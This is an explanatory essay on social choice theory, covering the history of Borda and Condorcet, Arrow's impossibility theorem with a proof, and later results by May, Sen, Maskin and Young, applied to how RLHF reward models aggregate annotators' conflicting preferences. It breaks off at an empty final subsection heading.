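# Social choice theory and the setting of objectives for AI

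## What does social choice theory study?

Social choice theory studies how a group of people who disagree can reach one decision, or one ordering of the options, from what each member wants or believes. Elections are the most familiar example, but the same mathematics covers juries, committees, expert panels and governments that weigh the welfare of their citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as a cluster of models and results rather than a single theory. Its modern form dates from around 1950, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. More recently, the field has been applied to AI language models, because companies train them on many people's judgments about which answers are better and need a way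 to resolve disagreements among those people.

### The basic model

A problem in social choice starts with a set of *alternatives*, the options the group must choose from, such as candidates, tax rates, or possible answers to a question. Each person ranks them. In the standard model, a ranking must compare every pair of alternatives and be transitive, so that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The list of everyone's rankings is called a *profile*. An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that takes a profile and returns a collective result.

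Some rules return a group ranking of all the alternatives, and others return only a winner. Economists call the first kind a social welfare function and the second a social choice function, and the textbook chapter *Aggregation* applies these terms to machine learning. A ranking also identifies the winner, but a mayoral election that returns only a winner doesn't show which losing candidate the city would have liked next. A rule can also return a number for each alternative. These scores rank the alternatives and show how far apart they are, and they are the form of output that matters most for AI training.

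When two people choose between two alternatives, there are four profiles, and a rule can assign each profile one of three outcomes (either alternative or a tie). That makes 3⁴ = 81 possible rules. With three people, there are 3⁸ = 6,561. Most of these are absurd, so theorists state conditions that a decent rule should meet and work out which rules meet them. This method gives a clean answer for two alternatives, but not for three or more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that handles every profile, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and responds to changed votes in the right direction, so that a single switched vote breaks a tie.

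### One profile, two winners

Suppose 100 people judge three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. Fifty-five of them rank A over B over C. The other 45 rank B over C over A.

*Plurality* counts only first places, as most British and American elections do. *Pairwise majority* holds a separate vote on each pair of alternatives. An alternative that beats every other one in these votes is a *Condorcet winner*. The *Borda count* gives each alternative points for its place on each person's list, here 2 for first, 1 for second and 0 for last, and adds them up.

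| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places (plurality) | 55 | 45 | 0 | A |
| Pairwise contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda points | 110 | 145 | 45 | B |

People's preferences are the same in every row. A majority prefers A to each rival. Nobody ranks B last, while 45 people rank A last.

The two counts also use the pairwise votes differently. An alternative's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives across its pairwise contests. B receives 45 against A and 100 against C, for a total of 145, while A receives 55 in each of its contests, for a total of 110. This means that a randomly chosen person prefers B to a randomly chosen rival 72.5 per cent of the time, and A only 55 per cent of the time. Pairwise majority counts only who wins each contest and ignores the margin, so A's narrow win over B weighs as much as B's unanimous win over C.

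### Borda and Condorcet

Both ways of counting are named after members of the Paris Academy of Sciences. One of them, Jean-Charles de Borda, was a naval officer and mathematician who thought plurality voting was defective. His *On elections by ballot* imagines 21 electors and three candidates. Eight electors put A first, seven put B first and six put C first, so A wins by plurality. But the thirteen who voted for B or C all put A last, so A would lose a straight vote against either rival by 13 to 8. A wins under plurality because B and C split those thirteen votes. Borda's points system ranks the candidates C, B, A, the reverse of the plurality order.

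Borda argued that the step from third place to second should be worth as much as the step from second to first, because a ballot gives no reason to put the middle candidate nearer to one end than to the other, and because the equality of the electors requires the same place to have the same value on every list. His argument rests on ignorance of how strongly people feel, and the value given to second place can decide the outcome. In the 55/45 profile, B wins if a second place is worth more than about 18 per cent of a first place, and A wins if it is worth less.

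The Marquis de Condorcet, the Academy's permanent secretary, preferred to decide elections by pairwise majorities, as he wrote in a 1785 treatise that Barnett (2021) translates in part in *The French Connection*. Condorcet thought Borda's method was simple but, like plurality, could go against the majority. He showed this with an election of 81 voters, which Barnett sets out. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, but B wins on points. B would win under any points that make a first place worth more than a second, because both candidates have eleven last places and B has 39 first places to A's 31.

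Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, found no evidence in the Academy's minutes of the controversy that later writers imagined between the two men. Condorcet announced the treatise on 14 July 1784. A week later Borda read a paper to claim priority for ideas he dated to 1770. Condorcet had it printed in the volume for 1781, which was then in press, and this is why many histories give the misleading date of 1781.

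Condorcet applied probability theory to voting, which Borda's paper does not do. He treated a vote as evidence about which decision is correct. If each juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. Three jurors who are each right 60 per cent of the time reach a correct majority verdict about 65 per cent of the time. This result, the jury theorem, assumes that there is a correct answer, and when people simply want different things, there is none for a larger group to converge on.

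### Majorities that go round in a circle

Condorcet also found the weakness of pairwise voting. Suppose 99 people are split into three groups of 33. The first group ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 66 to 33. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and it can occur even though each person's ranking is consistent. There is no Condorcet winner, and whichever answer the group adopts, two thirds of its members prefer the same alternative to it. Borda scores cannot form a cycle, because they are numbers, but here they produce a tie, with 99 points for each answer. Plurality also produces a tie.

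The example's perfect symmetry makes it easy to follow, but a cycle can occur without it. Condorcet's own example, in Barnett's translation, has 60 voters, who prefer B to C by 42 to 18, C to A by 35 to 25, and A to B by 33 to 27. Condorcet thought this could be resolved by accepting the majorities in order of size and disregarding the weakest where it contradicts the rest, which here ranks B first, C second and A third. His instructions for more than three candidates are so obscure that scholars still argue over what they mean.

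Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* as Lewis Carroll, worked much of this out again in three pamphlets between 1873 and 1876, apparently without having read the French work. McLean (2019), in *Voting*, reports that the pages of Borda's paper are still uncut in the copy at Christ Church, Dodgson's college. Dodgson first recommended what was in effect the Borda count, and the college tried it in an election. Becker beat Baynes by 48 points to 47, but Baynes won the direct vote between them and got the post. In the next pamphlet, Dodgson made pairwise voting the main method and kept the Borda count in reserve. In the third, *A method of taking votes* (1876), he described majorities that run in a circle as "cyclical", which is the origin of the modern term. He proposed that the electors then debate further and revise their lists if they wished,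 and that there be no election if the cycle persisted.

The Scottish economist Duncan Black rediscovered cycles in the 1940s and did most to bring the earlier writers back to notice. Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, explains that Black, who had trained and taught at Glasgow, hoped to apply the economist's tools of preference schedules and equilibrium to politics. His best-known result concerns alternatives that lie along a line, such as tax rates. If everyone has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they lie from it, majorities cannot form a cycle, and (with an odd number of voters) the median voter's favourite beats every other alternative. Black did not think this result identified one correct procedure for committees in general. Black (1991), in *Arrow's Work and the Normative Theory of Committees*, held that a committee should pick the option that stands highest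 "on average" in its members' preferences, and that there is more than one kind of average.

According to McLean, whom Barnett quotes, scholars discovered voting theory four times and lost it after each of the first three. Ramon Llull and Nicholas of Cusa made the first discovery in the Middle Ages, while thinking about church and imperial elections, and Arrow made the fourth.

### From ballots to a learned score

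The developers of a language model cannot write down everything that makes an answer good, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train the model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. Paid annotators read a prompt and two candidate answers and mark the better one. From many comparisons, the developers fit a *reward model*, a learned function that gives any answer a numerical score. They fit it so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people choose the higher-scoring one. Equal scores predict an even split, and a wide gap predicts near-unanimity. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This changes the model's *policy*, its probabilities of giving each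 possible answer to a prompt.

Fitting scores to annotators' comparisons aggregates their judgments, even if it doesn't look like a vote and nobody intended it to. Suppose the annotators are the 100 people of the earlier example, and each comparison comes from a random person and a random pair of answers. A beats B in 55 per cent of their comparisons and beats C in 55 per cent too. For the gaps between scores to predict those figures, B and C must have the same score, a little below A's. But B beats C every time, so B's score must also be far above C's. No three scores can meet all these conditions. The fitting procedure still returns three scores, trading off the judgments of the 55 against those of the 45. Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, the standard procedure orders answers by their Borda scores, so B would receive the highest reward although a majority prefers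 A.

Developers have usually described the step as statistical estimation instead. On that view, the annotators are interchangeable, there is one underlying standard of quality, and conflicting labels are noise around it. This is close to Condorcet's picture of the jury, and it is reasonable for arithmetic, where an annotator who marks the wrong sum as better has made a mistake. Halpern and colleagues grant that the method has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. This view is much less convincing for an answer about abortion, or about how blunt a model should be with someone in distress. If the 45 want something different from what the 55 want, collecting more comparisons will measure the disagreement more precisely but will not resolve it.

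A learned score also differs from an election result in how it is made and used. Here, *machine-speed optimisation* means that a machine optimises hard for an objective learned from samples and applies it to every decision without a fresh vote. In an election the voters rank the actual candidates, whereas annotators see a tiny fraction of the answers a model could give. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model has to extrapolate to answers nobody compared, to prompts nobody tested, and from the annotators to the much larger population that will use the system.

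Developers choose how strongly training optimises the policy for the score, a setting called the *optimisation strength* β. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, and a larger β weakens that penalty. Suppose the untrained policy gives two answers equally often, and their scores differ by 0.1. In the idealised formula for the trained policy, β = 1 moves the split from 50/50 to about 52/48. With β = 50, the higher-scoring answer appears more than 99 per cent of the time. A small error or a debatable compromise in the scores can thus become an almost fixed pattern of behaviour. Even if a reward model aggregates people's views acceptably, the policy trained on it may not.

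After that, the model answers each new prompt from its existing policy, and nobody polls the 100 people again. When Dodgson's electors found a cycle, they could debate further and adjourn without electing anyone. A deployed model can't put off a decision this way unless its developers build in that option. The developers' resolution of the dispute between the 55 and the 45 applies in every relevant conversation until they change the model.

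## What did Arrow prove, and what question was he answering?

Condorcet had shown that majority votes on pairs of alternatives can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In 1948 Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty. With three or more alternatives, every rule that turns people's rankings into a collective ranking either breaks one of a few modest conditions or always follows a single person. Arrow was trying to explain what it could mean for a country to have preferences, and had not set out to study elections.

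### A question at RAND

Arrow, a Columbia graduate student, spent the summer of 1948 at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, which did research for the US Air Force. He had worked for a couple of years on a dissertation he no longer believed in. RAND's researchers were applying game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, to conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. A game needs a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived such numbers from an individual's preferences. Arrow recalled in Kelly's *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (1987) that the philosopher Olaf Helmer told him he found this use of game theory disturbing, because neither country is an individual.

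Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with the problem through Abram Bergson's social welfare function, and Helmer asked him to write up the explanation. Bergson had introduced the function in 1938, and Paul Samuelson had given a full account in 1947. The function, written W(U₁, …, Uₙ), takes the utility, or level of well-being, of each of n people in a given state of society and returns one number for how good that state is. Whoever chooses W makes an ethical judgment about how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

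Economists wanted such a function because they had largely stopped comparing different people's satisfaction and instead looked for changes that help somebody and hurt nobody. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), where he published the theorem, explains why this is too weak a guide. Under the usual assumptions, a government that abolishes a tax on one commodity can redistribute income so that everybody gains. But many redistributions would do that, some better for one person and some for another, and the government would need something like Bergson's function to choose among them.

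When Arrow began to write, he dropped the utility numbers, which he regarded as disguised rankings. The obvious way to combine the rankings was a majority vote on each pair of alternatives, but he already knew that such votes could form a cycle. He had found this for his dissertation, when he imagined a firm whose shareholders had different expectations about the future and voted on its investments. At the time he had treated the cycle as a nuisance. Now he thought he just needed a more ingenious rule, and he tried several, probably including a points system that he did not know was Borda's. At some point he noticed that he was using only people's preferences among the alternatives under consideration. This seemed natural to him, and he told Kelly that he might have been more disturbed if he had realised how much depended on it.

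About a week later he showed a colleague a proof that every rule of this kind must give one person control over some pair of alternatives. He thought different people might still control different pairs, and tried to construct an example of this to tidy up the exposition. He found instead that anyone who controls one pair must control them all, and one night he saw the whole proof.

Herrade Igersheim, in the abstract of a talk at the University of Lausanne, dates Arrow's RAND report on the result to 26 September 1948. Dimand (2023), in *The emergence of social choice at the Cowles Commission, 1948–1952*, traces chronological errors in some accounts to an influential reminiscence in which Arrow misremembered when he was at RAND and when he presented the theorem to the Econometric Society. He gave that talk in December 1948, according to a note in the 1950 paper. An audience member objected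 that he had left freedom out of his list of essential values. Arrow had called the result an impossibility theorem, but he published it as the "possibility theorem" because his superior, Tjalling Koopmans, found the original name too pessimistic.

### The conditions

The theorem concerns rules that rank three or more alternatives for a finite group of at least two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in the form that is now standard:

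- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule returns a result for every possible profile.
- *Transitive ranking*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- *No dictator*: there is nobody whose every strict preference appears in the collective ranking, whatever the others prefer.

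Arrow's theorem is that no aggregation rule meets all five.

Unanimity and the ban on dictators need little defence. An unrestricted domain makes sense because a group usually has to choose a rule before it knows what preferences people will report. Similarly, the developers of a language model choose a procedure for fitting scores before the annotators have compared anything.

A transitive ranking matters to a group that must choose repeatedly from a changing set of alternatives. Arrow's example, from the early Cold War, is a community that may have to choose among disarmament, cold war and hot war, though not all three will always be available. With a transitive ranking, the community can choose the highest-ranked alternative available, but if its preferences form a cycle, no alternative ranks highest when all three are available.

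To justify the independence condition, Arrow imagined an election in which voters rank all the candidates and then one candidate dies. He argued that the officials should strike out the dead candidate's name and work from what remains. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after the poll. He acknowledged that all his conditions are value judgments open to question, and critics have questioned independence most.

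### A proof

In Arrow's proof, a group of people is *decisive* for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever all the group's members do, regardless of everyone else's rankings. Unanimity makes the whole population decisive for every pair. The proof shows that every decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group.

The proof begins with a discovery that surprised Arrow: a group with power over one pair of options also has power over other pairs. Suppose the collective ranking puts A above B when everyone in some group prefers A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. By independence, it will do so whenever people divide over A and B in this way. Now consider a profile in which every member of the group ranks A over B over C, while everyone else puts B at the top and may place A and C in either order. The collective ranking has A above B, by our assumption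 about the group, and B above C, because everybody agrees on that. By transitivity, it also has A above C. This holds whatever the people outside the group think about A and C, and the collective order of A and C depends only on people's opinions about those two, so the group is decisive for A over C.

The same reasoning works with C at the top of the members' ranking. Suppose the members rank C over A over B, while everyone else puts A last and orders B and C freely. Everybody prefers C to A, and the group's preference puts A above B, so C finishes above B. The group is therefore decisive for C over B. Repeating these two steps shows that it is decisive for every pair.

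Next, take any decisive group with at least two members and divide it into two parts, the Reds and the Blues. Call everyone outside the group the Greens. Give the three the rankings that make up a Condorcet cycle:

| | Ranking | B or C? | A or C? | A or B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reds | A, B, C | B | A | A |
| Blues | B, C, A | B | C | B |
| Greens | C, A, B | C | C | A |

The Reds and Blues together are decisive and both prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. The order of A and C depends on the rule. If the ranking puts A above C, the Reds have prevailed against everyone else on that pair. A group that does this on one pair is decisive for every pair, so the Reds are decisive for every pair. If the ranking does not put A above C, C is at least level with A, so B, which is above C, must also be above A. Only the Blues prefer B to A, so in this case the Blues are decisive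 for every pair.

Either way, a smaller group has all the power that the larger one had, and the same argument applies to it. If we start with 100 people and divide each group as evenly as possible, we reach one person in at most seven rounds. That person is a dictator in the sense of the theorem. The word describes only how the rule responds to rankings, so the dictator need not have seized power or even know about having it.

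A rule can't avoid this by declaring a tie whenever people disagree, as the two-person proof in the 1950 paper shows. Suppose one person ranks A over B over C and the other ranks C over A over B. Both prefer A to B, so the rule must rank A above B. They disagree about B and C, so those two tie, which puts A above C. But they also disagree about A and C, so those two should tie.

The shrinking argument works only because the group is finite. With infinitely many people, the shrinking can continue forever without reaching a single person, and Arrow accepted that his conditions are then consistent. But ever smaller groups would still control the outcome, and he told Kelly that the spirit of the ban on dictators ought to exclude this.

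Arrow's original version also contained a mistake. It required people to be free to rank some three alternatives in any order, but allowed restrictions on how they ranked the others. Under those conditions, the proof establishes only a dictator over those three. Arrow had thought it obvious that a rule with no dictator over all the alternatives has none over any three of them. Julian Blau showed him that this does not follow, and published the correction in 1957. Arrow immediately saw that he could repair the theorem by requiring the rule to handle every possible profile, because a dictator over any three alternatives is then a dictator over all of them. He restated the conditions in the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*.

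### Where the Borda count fails

In the earlier example, where 55 people rank A over B over C and 45 rank B over C over A, B wins the Borda count by 145 points to A's 110. If C is removed, a first place is worth one point and a last place nothing, so A wins by 55 to 45. The winner therefore depends on whether C is on the list, even though every voter ranks B above C.

Strictly speaking, independence compares two profiles over the same alternatives, with none removed. The Borda count fails this version too. If C stays on the list but the 45 change their minds about it and rank B over A over C, nobody has changed their view of A against B. But A now has 155 points and B still has 145, so the collective order of A and B has reversed.

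| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 45 rank B, C, A | 110 | 145 | 45 |
| The 45 rank B, A, C | 155 | 145 | 0 |
| C is off the list | 55 | 45 | – |

The result reverses because the scores depend on how far apart A and B are on each person's list. When the 45 rank C between B and A, each gives B two points more than A, for a total lead of 90. Each of the 55 gives A one point more than B, for a lead of 55, so B wins. When the 45 move C to the bottom, B's lead among them shrinks to 45 points and A wins.

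A supporter of Borda could reply that C's position is useful evidence, because people who place another answer between B and A may well care more about the difference than people who don't. Independence forbids a rule to use this evidence, however good it is. But the number of alternatives between B and A also depends on who drew up the list. Someone who wanted B to win could add several answers much like C.

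Reward models fitted in the standard way share this weakness to the extent that they rank answers by Borda score. Whether A or B gets the higher reward can depend on whether C was among the answers the annotators compared.

Pairwise majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity. In the usual example, three alternatives form a cycle, and a fourth could still rank above them all. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, proved that if a rule meets every condition except transitivity, some profile produces a cycle through all the alternatives, however many there are, leaving none in first place.

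### What the theorem does not rule out

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that, for each rule, some possible profile leads to a violation of his conditions. It does not show how often people hold such preferences. In the 55/45 profile, majority voting produces a valid ranking, A over B over C. Arrow thought the way forward was to find out whether people's actual preferences are restricted in some way that avoids such violations, as they are when the options can be placed along a single line and each person's preferences have a single peak on it.

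The theorem also does not cover rules that use more information than rankings contain. Suppose each of the 55 would gain one unit of well-being from having A instead of B, and each of the 45 would lose three. Then B does more good in total, by 135 units to 55. If each of the 45 would lose only half a unit, A does more good. The rankings are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must give the same result in both. Comparing the totals makes sense only if a unit means the same for different people, and Arrow built his framework on the assumption that it does not. He restated the theorem to include this assumption, saying that if nobody can compare one person's utility with another's, the only satisfactory ways of passing from individual to collective preferences are dictatorial or fixed in advance.

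Arrow had more doubts about measuring people's utilities than about adding them up. He described himself to Kelly as a frustrated utilitarian who would happily add up utilities if he knew where to get them. Anyone who concludes from his theorem that no AI system can serve everybody's preferences must therefore first show that the system has only people's rankings to work with.

### The dispute with the welfare economists

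In the 1950 paper Arrow applied the theorem to the function he had recommended to Helmer. He wrote that "we cannot construct a Bergson social welfare function" that meets his conditions and gives a true ranking for every set of individual tastes. If he was right, welfare economists had been relying on a function that could not exist.

The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that Arrow had required too much. When people's tastes change, Little wrote, we have "a new world and a new order", and there is no reason why the new order should resemble the old one in any particular way. Defenders of Bergson and Samuelson made the same objection. A Bergson function ranks states of society for a given population with its actual tastes, whereas independence specifies how the rankings for two different sets of tastes must match.

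For example, suppose that A, B and C in the earlier Condorcet cycle of 99 people are three budgets, and an observer believes that the interests of the poor should come first. If the 33 people who rank A over B over C are the poorest, she can adopt their ranking without contradicting herself. She doesn't need to work out how she would have ranked the budgets if some of the others had liked B less. Unanimity and transitivity are easy to satisfy when there is only one profile.

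For a time, economists argued over whether a theory of welfare should consider one profile or many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows later writers, among them Amartya Sen, in holding that the two sides really disagree about whether to require a welfare function's results for one profile to match its results for another. A Bergson function can cover many profiles if no such requirement is imposed. Independence is the requirement of this kind that leads to Arrow's impossibility result.

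Arrow conceded part of this. He distinguished people's *tastes*, which concern their own consumption, from their *values*, which include their ideas of justice. Bergson's function applies ethical values that everyone is assumed to share to people's differing tastes. Arrow's rules take people's differing values as their input, and he described them as, in effect, a method for choosing which Bergson function to use. He also admitted that independence is more doubtful for tastes. Suppose that a society has divided its bread and wine in a way everyone thinks fair, giving wine-lovers more wine and less bread, and then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not get more than an equal share of the bread to make up for losing what they liked best, because tastes for things nobody can have should not affect how people share the rest. But he offered this as his own value judgment,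 and a reasonable person could disagree.

Pearce (2021) still makes this objection in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calling it "an unfortunate idea" to impose independence on ethical ways of combining preferences. Pearce blames the influence of logical positivism, the philosophy that dismissed claims nobody could verify as meaningless. In Pearce's view, Arrow and most of the profession then made things worse by treating the theorem as a disturbing paradox. *How mathematical impossibility changed welfare economics*, a history of the theorem, claims that Arrow radically changed the mathematical model on which welfare economics rested.

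The theorem does not refute Bergson and Samuelson. Someone who has settled ethical views and is willing to compare one person's gains with another's can write down a Bergson function and use it consistently. But Arrow's first answer to Helmer still fails. To give the United States a payoff function, somebody has to decide whose ethical views will shape it, and Americans disagree about ethics as well as about bread and wine. Bergson's function doesn't help until they resolve that disagreement, and the theorem applies to any attempt to resolve it from rankings alone under Arrow's conditions.

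Arrow became less confident in the independence condition over the years. When Kelly asked him in 1986 which open problem he would most like to see solved, he chose the search for a weaker form of the condition. He no longer wanted to forbid comparing two alternatives by way of a third in every case, but he also did not want every collective choice to depend on everyone's entire ranking. He hoped that a condition between the two would allow a satisfactory rule to exist.

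## Can rankings alone ever yield a good collective choice?

A group that works only from rankings can choose well if it relaxes some of Arrow's requirements. It can confine itself to two alternatives, rely on people's preferences having a common structure, accept a collective preference that falls short of a ranking, or let the comparison between two alternatives depend on other alternatives. Each option has drawbacks, and which drawbacks are acceptable depends partly on whether votes express what people want or what they believe to be correct.

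### Two alternatives

Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three alternatives. For two, May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions: an unrestricted domain, *anonymity* (treating all voters alike), *neutrality* (treating both alternatives alike, so that the result switches if everybody switches sides) and *positive responsiveness* (gaining a switched vote never hurts an alternative and breaks a tie in its favour).

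To prove this, suppose there are 100 voters. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the vote is 50 to 50 and everybody switches sides, the count is still 50 to 50, so neutrality requires a tie. Positive responsiveness means that one more vote for A makes A the winner, and further votes for A cannot reverse that.

Every other rule breaks at least one condition, sometimes for a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a jury that needs a large majority to convict. This rule is not neutral, because defendants are presumed innocent.

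A group with more than two alternatives can apply majority rule to two at a time, but the order of the votes can decide the outcome. In the earlier cycle of 99 people, if A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C, but if B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. Annotators also compare two answers at a time. May's theorem supports following the majority on each pair, but it doesn't cover how to combine the pairs into one set of scores.

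### Preferences along a line

Duncan Black's condition, that people's preferences have a single peak along a common line, removes the cycles. Suppose five committee members must decide whether to open a library for 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 hours a week. Two members want 10 hours, and the other three want 20, 40 and 50 respectively. Each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

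The median favourite is 20 hours. In a vote between 20 and 10, the three members who want at least 20 vote for 20. In a vote between 20 and any longer option, the three who want at most 20 vote for 20. So 20 is the Condorcet winner, whether the member who wants 20 would choose 10 or 30 second.

Cycles disappear because, of any three alternatives on the line, nobody ranks the middle one last. In a Condorcet cycle, each alternative is last on somebody's list. Amartya Sen generalised this in 1966, showing that majorities cannot cycle if every set of three alternatives includes one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. The 55/45 profile from the first section meets this condition because nobody ranks B last. With B in the middle of the line, the median voter is one of the 55, so A wins.

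With an even number of voters, ties can still cause trouble. Suppose one person ranks C over A over B and another ranks B over C over A. These preferences are single-peaked, with C in the middle. A ties with B, and B ties with C, yet both people prefer C to A. One remedy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to add one fixed imaginary ballot with a single peak on the same line. This ballot breaks the ties but can't overturn a preference that the real voters share.

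A group that relies on single-peaked preferences gives up Arrow's requirement that the rule handle every profile. How much this matters depends on people's actual preferences. If all profiles were equally likely, cycles would become more common with more people and alternatives, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. There is also some evidence from deliberative opinion polls, in which citizens discuss an issue before giving their views, that discussion can bring preferences closer to being single-peaked.

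Arranging the options on a single line is plausible for opening hours or tax rates, but less so for a language model's answers, which can differ in accuracy, length, tone and political slant at once. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that the median result does not extend to alternatives that differ in more than one dimension. They give conditions under which the average voter's favourite cannot be beaten, but only if a challenger needs 64 per cent of the vote to replace it.

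### Relaxing transitivity

Arrow required the collective preference to be transitive, and in 1963 he defended this by arguing that a group's choice should not depend on the path it takes through the alternatives. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that this aim does not require full transitivity. Strict preferences must be transitive, so that A is above C whenever A is above B and B is above C. Ties need not be transitive, so A can tie with B, and B with C, while A is above C.

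This permits a rule that Arrow's conditions exclude. The rule ranks one alternative above another only when everyone prefers it, and otherwise declares a tie. In the 55/45 profile, everyone prefers B to C, so the rule ranks B above C and ties A with both. The group can discard C but has no way to choose between A and B.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that any rule meeting the weaker transitivity condition along with unrestricted domain, unanimity and independence creates an *oligarchy*, a group that can range from one person (Arrow's dictator) to everyone. Whenever all the oligarchs prefer A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B, whatever anyone else thinks. Each oligarch also has a veto, because the collective ranking never puts B above A if even one of them prefers A. If three of 100 people are oligarchs, they can overrule the other 97 whenever they agree, but their disagreements cause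 deadlock. If all 100 are, nearly every disputed question ends in a tie.

A group could instead settle a cycle with a *maximal lottery*, a random draw with odds set so that no other lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons. But this gives the group a probability for each alternative rather than a ranking.

### Letting other alternatives count

Late in life, Arrow hoped for a weaker independence condition that would still rule out the worst effects of irrelevant alternatives. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) proposes one, called *modified independence*. Under this condition, the collective order of A and B can depend only on how each person ranks the two and how many alternatives each person places between them.

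The usual argument for Arrow's stricter condition is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin illustrates this with an invented profile based on the 2016 Republican primaries:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump | Kasich | Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio | Kasich | Trump |
| 35% | Kasich | Trump | Rubio |

Trump wins by plurality, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to Trump, because Rubio takes first places that Kasich would otherwise have. Modified independence prevents this. Suppose the 25 per cent who rank Rubio first move him to last. Nobody has changed their order of Kasich and Trump or the number of candidates between them, so modified independence requires the collective order of those two to stay the same. But Kasich now has 60 per cent of the first places, and any sensible rule puts him above Trump. Plurality therefore fails modified independence, and so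 do runoff elections and the instant-runoff method that Americans call ranked-choice voting.

Maskin also strengthens the Borda supporter's argument that C's position is evidence of how strongly people feel. Suppose an observer knows how someone ranks three alternatives but knows nothing else that distinguishes them. On average, the difference in value between her first and third choices must be larger than the difference between adjacent choices. For example, if the three values are independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, the average difference is 1/2 between first and third and 1/4 between adjacent choices.

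Maskin proves that only the Borda count satisfies modified independence, unrestricted domain, versions of May's other three conditions for more than two alternatives, and two further requirements. The first is that if several separate groups arrive at the same strict ranking, its top alternative must also win when the groups combine. The second is continuity, which means that a strict collective preference survives a small enough change in the share of people who hold each ranking.

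The 55/45 profile shows how the conditions lead to Borda's result. The argument starts with a population split equally among the three rankings of a Condorcet cycle: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Anonymity and neutrality force a tie, because if A finished above B, symmetry would also put B above C and C above A.

Two thirds of the people rank A immediately above B, and one third rank B two places above A. Under modified independence, the collective ranking of A and B depends only on these shares, so any profile with the same shares must also produce a tie between them. By positive responsiveness, A finishes above B if more than two thirds rank it immediately above B, and below B if fewer do. In the 55/45 profile only 55 per cent do, so B must win.

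Someone who thinks A should win can still resist this argument. Pairwise majority voting satisfies all of Maskin's conditions except unrestricted domain, which it fails because it gives no ranking when there is a cycle. The argument for B uses what a rule must do in a three-way split to draw a conclusion about a profile in which majorities are consistent. A majoritarian can reply, much as Little replied to Arrow, that the three-way split has no bearing on this case.

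The theorem also leads to a comparison between people that does not appear in its conditions. Under Borda, one person who ranks B two places above A exactly offsets two people who rank A one place above B. Maskin's argument about averages concerns differences within one person's ranking, so it does not show that the 45 care twice as much as the 55. The argument also assumes that a group adopts the rule before knowing the alternatives, so it does not cover a list that someone has padded to help B.

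Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by adding a condition that limits how much a small change in voters' preferences can affect the outcome.

### Young on Borda and Kemeny

H. Peyton Young had already characterised the Borda count in 1974, without using independence. His central condition is that an alternative that comes top in each of several separate groups must come top when the groups combine. With anonymity and neutrality, this leaves only *scoring rules*, which give fixed points for each place on a list. Plurality is also a scoring rule, so Young used two more conditions to single out the Borda count. If every pairwise vote is a tie, all the alternatives must tie, and in a group of one, that person's favourite must win.

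A rival is *Kemeny's rule*, named after the mathematician John Kemeny. It chooses the ranking that disagrees least with people's own rankings, counting one disagreement each time a person orders a pair of alternatives differently. In 1978 Young and Arthur Levenglick proved that it is the only neutral rule that meets two conditions. It never ranks an alternative immediately below one that a majority likes less, and if it gives two separate groups the same ranking, it also gives that ranking when the groups combine.

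In the 55/45 profile, the ranking A over B over C produces 90 disagreements, because each of the 45 disagrees with it about two pairs. B over C over A produces 110, and B over A over C produces 100. Kemeny's rule therefore ranks A first, while Borda's ranks B first. Each rule is the only one that satisfies its own list of conditions, so someone who finds both lists reasonable needs another way to choose between the rules.

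### When there is a correct answer

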